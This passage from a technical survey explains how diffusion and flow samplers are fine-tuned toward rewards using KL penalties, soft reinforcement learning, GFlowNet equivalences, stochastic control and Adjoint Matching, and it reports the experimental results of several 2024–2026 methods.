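| MM | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 |

Deleu and colleagues prove that the correction works with any fixed backward policy. It multiplies the weight of each path by the path's backward probability. The backward probabilities of all the paths to one object add up to 1, so the object's total weight doesn't depend on how many ways there are to build it.

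### Why a KL penalty needs no correction

The KL penalty avoids this problem in reward fine-tuning, where it could otherwise be severe because a diffusion sampler can reach the same image through a continuum of paths. Deleu (2024), in *Generative Flow Networks*, proves that with a penalty towards a reference policy, finished objects follow the reward-tilted distribution, which is proportional to p(x)exp(r(x)/α), where p(x) is the probability of x under the reference policy, summed over all paths.

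Suppose a pre-trained sampler builds the molecules by choosing each fragment with equal probability. It produces LM half the time, and this weighting is now something to preserve. If exp(r) is 3 for LM and 1 for the others, tilting gives LM a probability of 1.5/(0.25 + 1.5 + 0.25) = 0.75. The KL-penalised optimum gives the same result, because from either L or M it chooses LM with probability 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75.

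We can also see this by rewriting the objective. A path's probability under the base sampler is the probability of its finished object times the probability of that path given the object, p(path) = p(x)P_B(path|x). The penalised reward of a path is therefore

r(x) − α log(π(path)/p(path)) = [r(x) + α log p(x)] + α log P_B(path|x) − α log π(path).

The last term is the entropy bonus, and the term before it is the backward-policy correction. So the KL penalty already contains the correction, which uses the base sampler's backward probabilities. The bracket changes the target from exp(r/α) to p exp(r/α).

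For a well-trained diffusion model, the backward probabilities are those of the process that adds noise to data. With this choice, the flow through an intermediate state is

F_t(x) = p_t(x) exp(V_t(x)/α),

where V_t is the soft value under the base sampler. The gradient of log F_t is then the base model's score plus the value gradient divided by α. (The formula describes a flow that also reweights the starting noise, which DDPO and DPOK leave fixed.)

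### Log flow as value

Tiapkin and colleagues prove, for α = 1, that soft reinforcement learning with the corrected rewards has the same solution as a GFlowNet. The optimal policy is the GFlowNet's forward policy, the soft value of a state is the log of the flow through it, and the soft action value is the log of the flow along the move. In the example, the flow through L is 3/2, so V(L) = log(3/2). For other values of α, the logs are multiplied by α, and the backward-policy rewards must be too, or the bias returns.

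They also show how an imperfect policy affects the samples. For any policy π, the shortfall in soft value at the start satisfies

V*(s_0) − V^π(s_0) = α KL(π paths‖optimal paths) ≥ α KL(π objects‖target).

A policy that scores within δ of the best therefore produces objects whose distribution is within a KL divergence of δ/α from the target. The same identity holds for KL-penalised fine-tuning from a fixed starting point, by the path formula in the previous section. It applies to the policy's true score and does not bound a critic's errors. A small α also weakens the bound. At α = 0.001, a score 0.01 below the best allows a KL divergence of up to 10.

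Earlier experiments had found ordinary soft reinforcement learning much worse than GFlowNet training. Tiapkin and colleagues attributed this to those experiments, which left out backward-policy rewards and used the wrong entropy weight. They corrected both and tested a variant of soft Q-learning on grids, molecules and 120-bit strings. On the molecule task, which had about 10^16 states and up to 2,000 actions in each, the method matched the target better than two standard GFlowNet losses and about as well as a third, and it found more distinct high-reward molecules than all three. On the grids, it learned fastest when every method used the same fixed backward policy, but one GFlowNet loss sometimes overtook it when used with a learned backward policy.

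Deleu compares the training losses directly. A common GFlowNet loss comes from the detailed balance condition, F(s)P_F(s′|s) = F(s′)P_B(s|s′), where P_F is the forward policy. The loss is the squared log of the ratio between the two sides. Soft Q-learning reduces the squared error in the soft Bellman equation, Q(s, s′) − R(s, s′) − V(s′). Set V(s) = α log F(s), Q(s, s′) = V(s) + α log P_F(s′|s) and R(s, s′) = α log P_B(s|s′). The error becomes

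Q(s, s′) − R(s, s′) − V(s′) = α log [F(s)P_F(s′|s) / (F(s′)P_B(s|s′))],

so the soft Q-learning loss is α² times the detailed balance loss.

This version applies when the reward comes only at the end. Some rewards are sums of terms that can be computed earlier, such as a score for a pair of variables once both have values. The forward-looking detailed balance loss uses each term as soon as it is available. If r(s, s′) is the part of the reward from the move s to s′, the Bellman reward is r(s, s′) + α log P_B(s|s′), and the log on the right-hand side gains the term −r(s, s′)/α. The flow in this loss leaves out rewards already collected, so α times its log is the value of the rewards still to come. Deleu proves that the soft Q-learning loss is again α² times the GFlowNet loss.

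| Soft reinforcement learning with corrected rewards | GFlowNets |
|---|---|
| Soft value V(s) | α × log flow through s |
| Soft action value Q(s, s′) | α × log flow from s to s′ |
| Optimal policy | Forward policy |
| Soft Q-learning loss | α² × detailed balance loss |
| Path consistency loss | α² × subtrajectory balance loss |

The GFlowNet and soft Q-learning losses are equal on each move, so the equality holds for data from any policy, whereas the equivalence that Schulman and colleagues found between policy gradients and soft Q-learning requires data from the current policy. Training can still differ because Q-learning usually computes its targets with an older copy of the network. The equality also requires a fixed backward policy, but many GFlowNets learn theirs. The proofs cover finite graphs, although Deleu shows that GFlowNet losses extend to continuous states under some conditions.

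### The same terms for diffusion models

The 2024 tutorial by Uehara and colleagues applies this vocabulary to diffusion models. Value-weighted sampling does not change the base network. It draws each step from Todorov's optimal policy, which for small Gaussian steps amounts to Kappen's shift along the value gradient. The values can come from soft Q-learning, path-integral control or path consistency learning, which Uehara and colleagues regard as essentially the same method as the usual GFlowNet losses.

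In this scheme classifier guidance, an older technique for making a diffusion model produce images of a chosen class y, is a form of value-weighted sampling. Let the reward be log P(y|x_1) and α = 1. Then

exp(V_t(x)) = E[P(y|x_1)|x_t = x] = P(y|x_t = x),

so the soft value is the log-probability that a classifier trained on half-finished images assigns to the class. People had thus been training soft value functions for diffusion models before anyone applied DDPO to them.

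For a general reward, no such classifier exists. Universal guidance instead applies the reward to the network's prediction of the finished image, as a rough substitute for the value. Black and colleagues tried it with the aesthetic reward on 50 images of a wolf. The average score rose from 5.95 to 6.14, compared with 6.63 for DDPO. Each image took almost two minutes instead of four seconds. The test used one prompt and settings meant for style transfer, so it is weak evidence of how well guidance with an accurate value would do.

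### Language models

Text generation is a simpler case of the same decision process. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). Only one path leads to each finished text, so even a plain entropy bonus needs no correction. The KL divergence between paths also equals the divergence between finished texts, so the upper bound used in DPOK would be exact.

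A language model gives each possible next token a number, its logit ℓ(a), and chooses token a with probability exp(ℓ(a))/Σ_b exp(ℓ(b)). The optimal policy in soft reinforcement learning has the same form, with Q(s, a)/α in place of the logit. Rafailov and colleagues therefore proposed in 2024 reading a language model's logits as a Q-function.

We can read any language model's logits as optimal Q-values, whether or not it was trained on a reward, because we can always define a reward R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′) that makes the given Q optimal. Whether this is the intended reward depends on how close training came to the optimum. The model's probabilities also don't determine the value of a state, since adding a constant to all the logits in that state changes its value but not the probabilities. Comparing the model with its base model removes this ambiguity if the reward comes only at the end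 and training has reached the KL-penalised optimum. The log ratio for each token, multiplied by α, is then the change in soft value that the token brings.

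## 2024: continuous-time control and the bias from the starting noise

A diffusion or flow sampler starts from random noise, whereas a language model starts from a prompt, which fine-tuning has no reason to change. A penalty on the sampler's later steps does not change the distribution of that noise. Working in continuous time, several researchers found in 2024 that the value gradient determines the best fine-tuned sampler, but that, with the noise distribution unchanged, its outputs generally do not follow the reward-tilted distribution.

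### The control problem

Take the SDE sampler from the first section, write σ(t)² for 2ε_t, and let f_t = b_t + (σ(t)²/2)∇log p_t be its whole drift. Fine-tuning adds a correction u_t to this drift and maximises Kappen's objective, now with noise that varies over time:

E[ r(X_1) − (α/2) ∫ |u_t(X_t)|²/σ(t)² dt ].

*Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applied this control problem to diffusion models, and *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control* (Tang, 2024) gave rigorous proofs.

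The penalty, or control energy, is α times the KL divergence between the paths of the two samplers from the same starting point. Todorov's short-step calculation gave the reason: each step contributes h|u|²/(2σ²), which is the average evidence that the step gives about which sampler produced it. Girsanov's theorem adds up this evidence exactly. Along a path of the fine-tuned sampler, the log of the ratio between its probabilities under the two samplers is

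∫ (u_t/σ(t))·dW_t + ½ ∫ |u_t|²/σ(t)² dt.

The first integral averages to zero, provided that u_t/σ(t) doesn't grow too wildly, and the second is the control energy divided by α.

Both samplers must have the same σ(t). Otherwise, one could tell immediately from a path's roughness which sampler produced it, and the divergence would be infinite. Like Kappen's cost, the penalty rules out any control of an ODE.

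### The value gradient as a drift

Todorov's optimal policy multiplies the base probability of each move from x to x′ by ψ_{t+h}(x′)/ψ_t(x), where ψ_t = exp(V_t/α) is Kappen's function. Probability theorists call this Doob's h-transform (their h is ψ here). They often use it to condition a random process on a future event, and ψ is then the probability that the event will happen, given the current state.

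For a short step, log ψ is nearly linear in x′, so the transform leaves the variance of the Gaussian step alone and only moves its mean. The result is Kappen's push along the value gradient, with the current noise level:

u*_t(x) = σ(t)² ∇V_t(x)/α.

In the two-point example with α = 1 and the memoryless SDE, the state x = 0.1 at t = 0.5 has value 0.71 and value gradient 0.81, and σ² is 2. The correction adds 1.63 to the base drift of 0.19. This corrected sampler raises the probability of reaching +1 from this state from 0.60 to 0.80.

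Uehara and colleagues warn against adding the reward gradient ∇r(x_t)/α to the drift, because a sample's value equals its reward only when the sample is finished, at t = 1. Another shortcut replaces the soft value with the expected reward. Tang notes that the size of the resulting error is unclear in general.

Now suppose that fine-tuning may also change the starting noise, at a cost of α times the KL divergence from the original noise. The optimum then multiplies the probability of every path by exp(r(x_1)/α)/Z, and the density of intermediate states becomes

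p*_t(x) = p_t(x) exp(V_t(x)/α)/Z.

This is the flow F_t from the GFlowNet correspondence, normalised. At t = 1 it is the reward-tilted distribution. Uehara and colleagues also prove that, for any finished sample, the paths leading to it have the same distribution as in the base model.

### What goes wrong when the noise stays fixed

At t = 0 the same formula requires starting noise with density p_0 exp(V_0/α)/Z, whereas samplers normally keep drawing from a standard Gaussian. With the noise fixed, Todorov's path formula applies separately from each starting point, so the starting point and the output have joint density

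p*(x_0, x_1) = p(x_0, x_1) exp((r(x_1) − V_0(x_0))/α).

Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, call the effect of the extra V_0 the initial value function bias. Averaging over the starting noise gives the density of the outputs:

p*(x_1) = p(x_1) exp(r(x_1)/α) E[exp(−V_0(x_0)/α) | x_1].

The last factor lowers the probability of outputs that tend to come from promising starting noise. The tilted distribution would give promising starting points a larger share of the samples, but each starting point keeps its original share because the control can only improve what happens afterwards.

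A Gaussian example shows the size of the effect. Let x_0 and x_1 be standard Gaussians with correlation ρ under the base sampler, and let r(x)/α = x. Tilting the output distribution by exp(x) moves its mean from 0 to 1 and leaves the variance at 1. From a given x_0, the base sampler's output has mean ρx_0 and variance 1 − ρ². Tilting that distribution raises its mean by its variance, to ρx_0 + 1 − ρ². Since x_0 has mean zero, the fine-tuned sampler's overall mean is 1 − ρ² instead of 1. At ρ = 0.8 this is 0.36, and for a deterministic sampler it is 0.

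The correlation depends on the noise in the sampler. If the data are standard Gaussian and training uses the mixture (1 − t)x_0 + t x_1, a constant noise level σ gives ρ = exp(−πσ²/4).

| Noise during sampling | Correlation ρ | Mean after fine-tuning (target 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| σ = 1 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| σ = 2 | 0.04 | 0.998 |
| Memoryless schedule | 0 | 1 |

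### Learning the starting distribution

One repair is to let the starting noise change, as the theory asks. Tang shows that the problem then splits in two. The first part finds the best control from each starting point, which gives V_0. The second chooses a noise distribution ν to maximise E_ν[V_0] − α KL(ν‖p_0). This is the reward fine-tuning problem again, with V_0 as the reward, and its solution is the tilted noise p_0 exp(V_0/α)/Z. In the Gaussian example, the tilted noise has mean ρ and contributes ρ² to the mean of the outputs, exactly the missing amount. (Later work on one-step generators uses the same idea, since all their randomness lies in the starting noise.)

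The tilted noise may have several separate peaks, so Uehara and colleagues train a second diffusion process to produce it. Their method, ELEGANT, has three stages:

1. Run the base model many times and train a network to predict V_0 from the starting noise.
2. Train a control that steers a simple random process from one fixed point to the tilted noise. This stage has no bias of its own, because its starting point isn't random.
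3. Train the main control, starting from the tilted noise.

Sampling then has to run both processes in turn. In the first stage, the exact method averages exp(r/α), which is numerically unstable when α is small, so Uehara and colleagues recommend predicting the plain reward instead. This is correct, up to a harmless constant, if the spread of rewards is the same from every starting point. The Gaussian example meets this condition, but the earlier two-step sampler doesn't, because its rewards vary after A but not after B.

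Uehara and colleagues tested ELEGANT on fluorescent proteins, short DNA sequences and images. On the proteins, it reached a reward of 0.98 at a KL divergence of 32 from the base model, compared with 0.96 and 95 for a policy-gradient method with a KL penalty. For the DNA sequences, they also knew the true reward, which the learned reward only approximates. Fine-tuning without a penalty scored 1.0 on the learned reward but 0.76 on the true one. ELEGANT scored 0.99 and 0.88, and the policy-gradient method scored 0.99 and 0.84. None of these comparisons removes only the learned starting noise, so we can't tell from them how much it contributed.

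Tang also bounds the total variation distance between the output distribution and the target, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If the learned control differs from the optimal one by at most η in root mean square at every time, this distance is at most (η/2)√(∫ dt/σ(t)²) plus a term for errors in the starting noise. Errors in the control therefore matter most where the sampler adds little noise.

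### The memoryless schedule

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remove the bias without changing the distribution of the starting noise. If x_1 is independent of x_0 under the base sampler, every starting point has the same value, V_0 = α log Z. The extra factor is then a constant, and the outputs follow the tilted distribution.

Their Proposition 1 states which noise schedules achieve this. For the mixture (1 − t)x_0 + t x_1, let η_t = (1 − t)/t. The sampler is memoryless if and only if σ(t)² = 2η_t + χ(t), where χ satisfies

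s · exp(−∫_s^t χ(v)/(2(1 − v)²) dv) → 0 as s → 0

for every later time t. The function χ can be zero, and it can even be somewhat negative. For example, *Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Models for Generation and Inverse Problems* (2025) shows that multiplying 2η_t by any constant between 0 and 1 (excluding 0) keeps the sampler memoryless.

The choice χ = 0 gives what Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call the memoryless noise schedule,

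σ(t)² = 2(1 − t)/t.

The noise is infinite at t = 0, which erases the starting point, and it falls to zero as the sample nears completion. Beyler and Bach (2026), in *Weighted Adjoint Matching*, explain the output's independence from the starting noise differently. With this schedule, the sampler is the exact time reversal of the process that gradually turns data into noise. That process ends in pure noise independent of the data, so its reversal starts from noise independent of the output. For diffusion models, the schedule gives the continuous-time limit of DDPM, the original step-by-step stochastic sampler. Methods that fine-tuned with DDPM steps would therefore have largely avoided the bias, whether or not their designers intended to.

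Most flow models generate with an ODE, so a fix that worked only with heavy noise would be of limited use. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that fine-tuning must use σ(t)² = 2η_t for the resulting network to produce the tilted distribution under every noise schedule, including zero noise.

The reason lies in how the drift depends on the score. A flow model with score s_t has an SDE drift of x/t + (σ²/2 + η_t)s_t(x). A model trained from scratch on the tilted distribution would have the score s_t + ∇V_t/α, and hence an extra drift of (σ²/2 + η_t)∇V_t/α. Optimal control adds σ²∇V_t/α. The two agree only when σ² = 2η_t. Fine-tuning then gives the network the velocity that flow matching would have learned from tilted data:

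b*_t(x) = b_t(x) + ((1 − t)/t) ∇V_t(x)/α.

The two-point example confirms this. At x = 0.1 and t = 0.5, the base velocity is 0.195 and the correction is 0.814, which add up to 1.009. Computing the velocity directly from data with 73 per cent of the weight on +1 gives the same number. The fine-tuned ODE reaches +1 from every starting value above −0.62, whereas the base ODE reaches it only from positive values. A deterministic sampler can thus produce the tilted distribution from unchanged noise, even though it could not have been trained directly with the path penalty.

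The choice of noise schedule matters even when the bias is small. In the Gaussian example, fine-tuning with constant noise σ = 2 reaches a mean of 0.998 if sampling uses the same noise. The same fine-tuned velocity gives a mean of about 0.37 when used in an ODE.

The velocities b_t of the base model and b*_t of an optimally fine-tuned one give the value gradient, ∇V_t = α(t/(1 − t))(b*_t − b_t), just as the log ratios between two policies give differences in soft value.

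### Adjoint Matching

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also introduced an algorithm for finding the optimal control. It needs a differentiable reward, but no critic. Along a sampled path, let g_t be the gradient of the eventual reward, minus the remaining penalty, with respect to X_t, while the random noise stays the same. Control theorists call this the adjoint state. Averaged over the continuations from x, it equals the gradient of the current sampler's value at x. At the optimum, it satisfies

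u*_t(x) = σ(t)² E[g_t | X_t = x]/α.

The network can therefore learn by regression. Each path supplies a noisy estimate of the value gradient, and least squares averages the estimates.

The adjoint state obeys an equation that runs backwards from g_1 = ∇r(X_1):

dg_t/dt = −(∇f_t)ᵀg_t − (∇u_t)ᵀ(g_t − αu_t/σ(t)²).

At the optimum, the average of g_t given the state is αu_t/σ(t)², so the last term averages to zero. Adjoint Matching drops this term and keeps the "lean" adjoint,

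dg_t/dt = −(∇f_t)ᵀg_t,

which involves only the base model's drift. This saves computation and can reduce the noise in the targets. One round of training has four steps:

1. Generate samples with the current model and the memoryless schedule.
2. Compute the reward's gradient at each finished sample.
3. Carry the gradient back along the path with the lean equation.
4. Train the network so that its change in velocity matches ((1 − t)/t) g_t/α, treating the paths and targets as fixed.

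In the Gaussian example the drift is linear, so the lean adjoint equals the value gradient on every path from the first round. In general, it equals the gradient of the current sampler's value only on average, and only at the optimum. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the optimal control is the only critical point of the expected loss. Beyler and Bach add that gradient descent isn't guaranteed to lower the loss or converge, because the targets change with the model. The uniqueness result also assumes that training can change the control freely at every state, which isn't possible for a network with finitely many parameters.

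An older alternative, also based on regression, reweights sampled paths to imitate the optimal sampler, but the variance of the weights grows exponentially with dimension. Another alternative differentiates the whole objective through the simulation. This works in high dimensions but can be unstable, and its most direct form needs a lot of memory.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues compared the methods on a text-to-image flow model at 512 × 512 pixels. The reward was ImageReward, multiplied by up to 12,500, which corresponds to α = 0.00008. Each run used 40,000 training prompts, and the methods had roughly equal computing time. The table gives scores on test prompts when the fine-tuned models generate with the ODE. CLIPScore measures agreement with the prompt, and HPS v2 is a model of human preferences that was not used in training. DRaFT-1 backpropagates the reward's gradient through only the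 last sampling step and has no KL penalty.

| Method | CLIPScore | HPS v2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.3 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| DRaFT-1 | 31.0 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| Differentiating through the simulation | 29.3 | 19.7 | 53.4 |
| Adjoint Matching, α = 0.001 | 31.4 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, α = 0.00008 | 31.7 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

Adjoint Matching scored about the same as DRaFT-1 on human preference, and its samples were considerably more diverse. A larger α preserved more of the base model's diversity, as the theory predicts. But nobody can compute the tilted distribution for images like these, so we can't tell from the scores whether the model reached it.

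The theory can be checked directly on smaller problems. Beyler and Bach fine-tuned a model of two Gaussian clusters in the plane, one with twice the variance of the other, using a reward for points near the horizontal axis. Both clusters are centred on the axis, but tilting favours the narrower one. At α = 0.1, its share should rise from 50 to 57 per cent. Adjoint Matching followed the predicted relationship between reward and share, except at high rewards, where the narrower cluster's share was even larger than predicted.

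Beyler and Bach regard this shift as a fault in the target. When they used Adjoint Matching to fine-tune a model of handwritten digits with a reward for brightness, the model produced 18.0 per cent zeros and only 3.4 per cent ones. They therefore penalised control more heavily early in sampling, when the digit is still undecided. Their new method, which no longer targets the reward-tilted distribution, produced 10.5 per cent zeros and 9.1 per cent ones at a slightly higher brightness.

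*The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier to tell real images from generated ones and used its log-odds as the reward. The ideal target is therefore known: if the classifier were perfect, tilting with α = 1 would give exactly the distribution of real images. Adjoint Matching lowered the FID of one ImageNet model from 9.38 to 2.62 without guidance. At α = 1, it improved the score in 15 of 16 combinations of model and image-comparison measure. Values of α well below 1 usually worked better, so either the classifier underestimated the differences or training stopped short of the optimum.

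### The cost of infinite noise

The proofs assume continuous time, but a real sampler takes finitely many steps, and the memoryless schedule is hardest to simulate at the start. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues shift the schedule slightly to avoid dividing by zero. If the shift equals one step h, then σ(0)² = 2/h, and the first step adds noise with variance h × 2/h = 2. The drift almost completely cancels the starting point, so the state ends up with a variance of about 2, while the network was trained for about 1. Smaller steps don't reduce this first error, because σ(0)² grows as h shrinks. But the variance after k early steps is about 1 + 1/k, so with smaller steps it gets close to 1 earlier in the trajectory.

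The published scores are consistent with a substantial simulation error. In exact arithmetic, the memoryless SDE and the ODE should produce the same distribution from the base model. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues measured a CLIPScore of 24.2 with the SDE and 28.3 with the ODE. After fine-tuning, the scores were closer, at 30.6 and 31.7. Part of the effect of fine-tuning may therefore have been to correct the stochastic sampler's errors.

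In *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) object that the large early noise leads to training on very noisy states and may weaken the reward signal, and that the schedule needs clipping near t = 0 and smaller steps. They switch to deterministic control, which they acknowledge doesn't produce the tilted distribution.

Their experiments only partly support the objection. When training covered all 50 steps of an ImageNet model, the deterministic version scored 0.290 on HPS v2 and the stochastic one 0.279, up from 0.183 for the base model. Training only the last ten steps made more difference than removing the noise. It raised both scores and put the stochastic version marginally ahead, at 0.319 against 0.316.

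A better simulation method may solve part of the problem. Beltran-Velez and colleagues developed a new integrator for the memoryless SDE and found it essential for stable training.

The difficulty is greatest for few-step samplers. With four steps and standard Gaussian data, the shifted schedule gives a variance of 2.06 after the first step, where the correct value is 0.625. The later steps bring the final variance back to 0.98 in this example because the exact score is known everywhere. A trained network's score may be inaccurate at states so far from its training data, so the same correction is not guaranteed.

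## 2025–2026: estimating the value of half-finished samples

The optimal sampler follows the gradient of the soft value, which depends on an average of exp(r(x_1)/α) over all the finished samples x_1 that an intermediate state could become. Nobody can compute this average exactly for an image model. Adjoint Matching avoids computing it by carrying the reward's gradient back along whole sampling paths. Other methods from 2025 and 2026 train a critic, or score the network's current guess at the finished sample. Many of these methods estimate something other than the soft value, which changes what the fine-tuned sampler does.

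### Training a critic

The simplest critic learns from complete runs. Generate a sample, score it, and pair the score with the intermediate states that led to it. Then train a network V_φ to minimise

E[(V_φ(x_t, t) − r(x_1))²].

This doesn't require the reward's gradient, so it works for rewards such as file size. But the best prediction under squared error is the average, so the critic learns the expected reward, E[r(x_1)|x_t]. Suppose a state leads to a reward of 0 or 2 with equal chance, and α = 1. The expected reward is 1, while the soft value is log((1 + e²)/2) = 1.43. When α is large compared with the spread of rewards,

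V_t(x) ≈ E[r(x_1)|x_t = x] + Var[r(x_1)|x_t = x]/(2α).

The critic therefore undervalues states with varied outcomes. As with ELEGANT, this matters only if some states have more varied outcomes than others.

A network could estimate the soft value by predicting exp(r/α), then taking α times the log of the prediction. But at α = 0.1, the two targets in this example are 1 and about 485 million, and a network trained on such numbers mostly fits the largest ones.

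Bootstrapping makes the targets more manageable. The critic learns from its own estimates at the next step, using the soft Bellman equation:

target for V_φ(x_t) = α log[(1/K) Σ_k exp(V̄(x_{t+h}^k)/α)].

Here the base model draws K possible next states from x_t, and V̄ is an older copy of the critic. This is soft Q-learning applied to a sampler. One step changes the value only a little, so the exponentials stay moderate.

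With one next state (K = 1), the log and the exponential cancel, so the critic learns the expected reward again. For small steps, K next states close roughly a fraction 1 − 1/K of the gap between the expected reward and the soft value. Bootstrapping also passes errors backwards, because a mistake near the end of sampling becomes part of the target for every earlier step.

### VARD: following the critic's gradient

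Dai, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *VARD*, train a critic on finished rewards from the base model, and then fine-tune the sampler to increase the critic's prediction. From the same state x_t, the fine-tuned sampler moves to x_{t+h} and the base sampler to x⁰_{t+h}. Training maximises

E[V_φ(x_{t+h}) − η|x_{t+h} − x⁰_{t+h}|²].

(The published formula has a plus sign before the penalty, which contradicts the paper's statement of the problem.) The critic's gradient reaches the sampler through x_{t+h}, so the reward doesn't have to be differentiable. VARD updates the sampler using this gradient, whereas DPOK used its value network only to reduce noise in its gradient estimates.

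The squared distance stands in for the KL penalty. Dai and colleagues show that its gradient is 2σ² times the gradient of the KL divergence between the two steps, where σ² is the variance of the step's noise. A fixed η therefore acts like α = 2ησ². If the noise decreases during sampling, the KL penalty weakens towards the end.

Because fine-tuning changes the sampler, the critic continues to train alongside it. In the earlier two-step sampler, state A has a soft value of 0.69. Updating the critic would change its estimate for that state from 0.24, which is too low, to 1.32, which is too high because the expected reward leaves out later KL penalties.

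In one experiment, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on HPS v2, the model of human preferences, and tested it on new prompts.

| Method | Average HPS v2 score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.270 |
| DDPO | 0.247 |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.347 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.354 |
| VARD without the penalty | 0.358 |
| VARD | 0.359 |

DRaFT-LV is a version of DRaFT-1 that averages the reward's gradient over several noisy copies of each image. VARD's lead over it is small, and the scores for the competing methods come from earlier papers. A critic is more useful when the reward has no gradient. Dai and colleagues also fine-tuned a protein generator, FoldFlow-2, to produce a wider mix of structures. The base model made almost only helices, and the fine-tuned one made many more beta sheets.

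Dai and colleagues consider VARD's main limitation to be its dependence on an accurate critic. The critic may need training in advance, and it uses extra GPU memory.

### AC-Flow: using the critic as a baseline

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback*, use a critic to weight training examples. Their method, AC-Flow, fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 3, which generates with an ODE and so has no step probabilities for a policy gradient. The model generates a sample x_1, mixes it with new noise x_0 to make x_t, and trains its velocity v_θ on

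w|v_θ(x_t) − (x_1 − x_0)|² + β|v_θ(x_t) − b_t(x_t)|², with w = exp(r̃(x_1) − V_φ(x_t)).

Here r̃ is the reward, rescaled to between 0 and 1 in each batch. The second term replaces the KL penalty and limits how far the samples can move from the base model's.

The critic learns to predict r̃ from the same mixtures, so it averages r̃ over the posterior distribution of endpoints, even though the model generates with an ODE. In the first section's two-point example, an initial critic would learn the memoryless SDE's value of about 0.6 instead of the ODE's value of 1.

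If the network has unlimited capacity, the critic changes the learned velocity only when the loss includes the second term. For a given x_t, the factor exp(−V_φ(x_t)) is the same for every endpoint, so it cancels from the weighted average that minimises the first term, and the reward weights alone would give the same velocity. When the second term is included, the critic evens out the balance between reward and penalty across states. Without the critic, the penalty would be relatively weaker at promising states.

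AC-Flow raised CLIPScore, the training reward, from 29.37 to 32.93. ImageReward, which training didn't use, rose from 0.13 to 1.20. A method that keeps the penalty but measures each reward against the batch average reached a CLIPScore of 30.97 with almost the same diversity as AC-Flow, which suggests that the critic helped. Both methods lost over 40 per cent of the base model's diversity, which fell from 4.77 to 2.77 with AC-Flow.

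Training was unstable without reward rescaling, and the sampler's loss reached about 10^12. The exponential weight could produce a loss this large, since a reward of 29 and an untrained critic that predicts zero give a weight of about 4 × 10^12. Rescaling brought the loss down to about 100. Fan, Cheng and colleagues also wait 500 training steps before using the critic, and limit the difference r̃ − V_φ to between −5 and 5. Since r̃ lies between 0 and 1, this limit takes effect only if the critic is badly wrong.

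### Scoring the predicted clean sample

A flow model already predicts the finished sample. Its velocity gives the average endpoint,

x̂_1(x) = x + (1 − t)b_t(x) = E[x_1|x_t = x],

and a diffusion network gives the same average through a relation known as Tweedie's formula. Like universal guidance, the shortcut uses r(x̂_1(x)) as the value of x, so it requires no critic.

Scoring the average endpoint gives a poor estimate of the value when that endpoint is unlike any real sample. Suppose a state ends at −1 or +1 with equal chance and the reward is r = 2x². Both outcomes score 2, so the true value is 2 for any α, but the average endpoint is 0, which scores 0. The same problem arises early in image sampling, when the model's prediction is a blurred average of many different images.

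With r = 1 + x, the outcomes score 0 and 2. The average endpoint now scores 1, which is the correct expected reward, but the soft value is still 1.43. The shortcut makes two errors, first using the reward of the average endpoint as the expected reward, then using the expected reward as the soft value. A linear reward removes only the first error.

The gradients matter more than the values. The table uses the two-point example at x = 0.1 and t = 0.5, with α = 1.

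| | r = 2x² | r = 1 + x |
|---|---|---|
| Soft value | 2 | 1.57 |
| Expected reward | 2 | 1.20 |
| Shortcut | 0.08 | 1.20 |
| Gradient of the soft value | 0 | 1.27 |
| Gradient of the shortcut | 1.52 | 1.92 |

In the first case, no steering can improve the reward, yet the shortcut pushes the sample to the right. In the second, the shortcut pushes in the correct direction but about 50 per cent too strongly. Both errors shrink towards the end of sampling, when the endpoint is nearly certain.

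Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, base their method, SQDF, on this shortcut because they regard critic training as unstable. SQDF minimises

E[−γ^k r(f(x_{t+h})) + α KL(p_θ(·|x_t)‖p(·|x_t))],

where f predicts the finished sample, k is the number of steps left after x_{t+h}, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The next state is the sampler's predicted mean plus noise, so the reward's gradient can pass through f and x_{t+h} to the network without going through the rest of the sampling path. The states x_t come from a store of earlier samples.

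Kang and colleagues reduce the error by using the discount to give less weight to early steps, where the prediction is worst. They also replace the average endpoint with the output of a consistency model, which generates a sharp image directly.

A consistency model corrects only part of the error, because it returns one possible ending. In the two-point example, a perfect one returns the sign of x. For r = 2x² this gives the correct value and gradient. For r = 1 + x it gives 2 on the right and 0 on the left, with no gradient on either side. (Stochastic flow maps, which appeared in 2026, can draw several possible endings.)

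The consistency model still helped in practice. Without it, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion v1.5 gave an aesthetic score of 7.10 instead of 7.87. Predicting the endpoint with two ODE steps also worked much better than using the average endpoint, but four steps made training unstable. Removing the discount eventually gave a higher aesthetic score but reduced diversity and agreement with the prompt.

Kang and colleagues also tested SQDF with a limited number of reward evaluations, which they used to train an approximate reward. SQDF reached a target aesthetic score of 7.87, and SEIKO, which backpropagates through the sampler and also has a KL penalty, reached 7.80. SEIKO's images matched their prompts far less well, with an ImageReward of −1.69 compared with 1.14 for SQDF.

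### Reward Score Matching

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that many fine-tuning methods perform the same kind of regression. The optimal model's score is the base model's score plus ∇V_t/α. Lee, Chang and colleagues rewrite each method's loss as

E[C(t)|s_θ(x_t) − (s_base(x_t) + Ψ_t)|²],

where s_θ is the score of the model in training, Ψ_t is an estimate of ∇V_t/α, usually with a hand-chosen weight, and C(t) sets the importance of each time. Methods that reuse samples for several updates have a further term that keeps the model close to its previous version.

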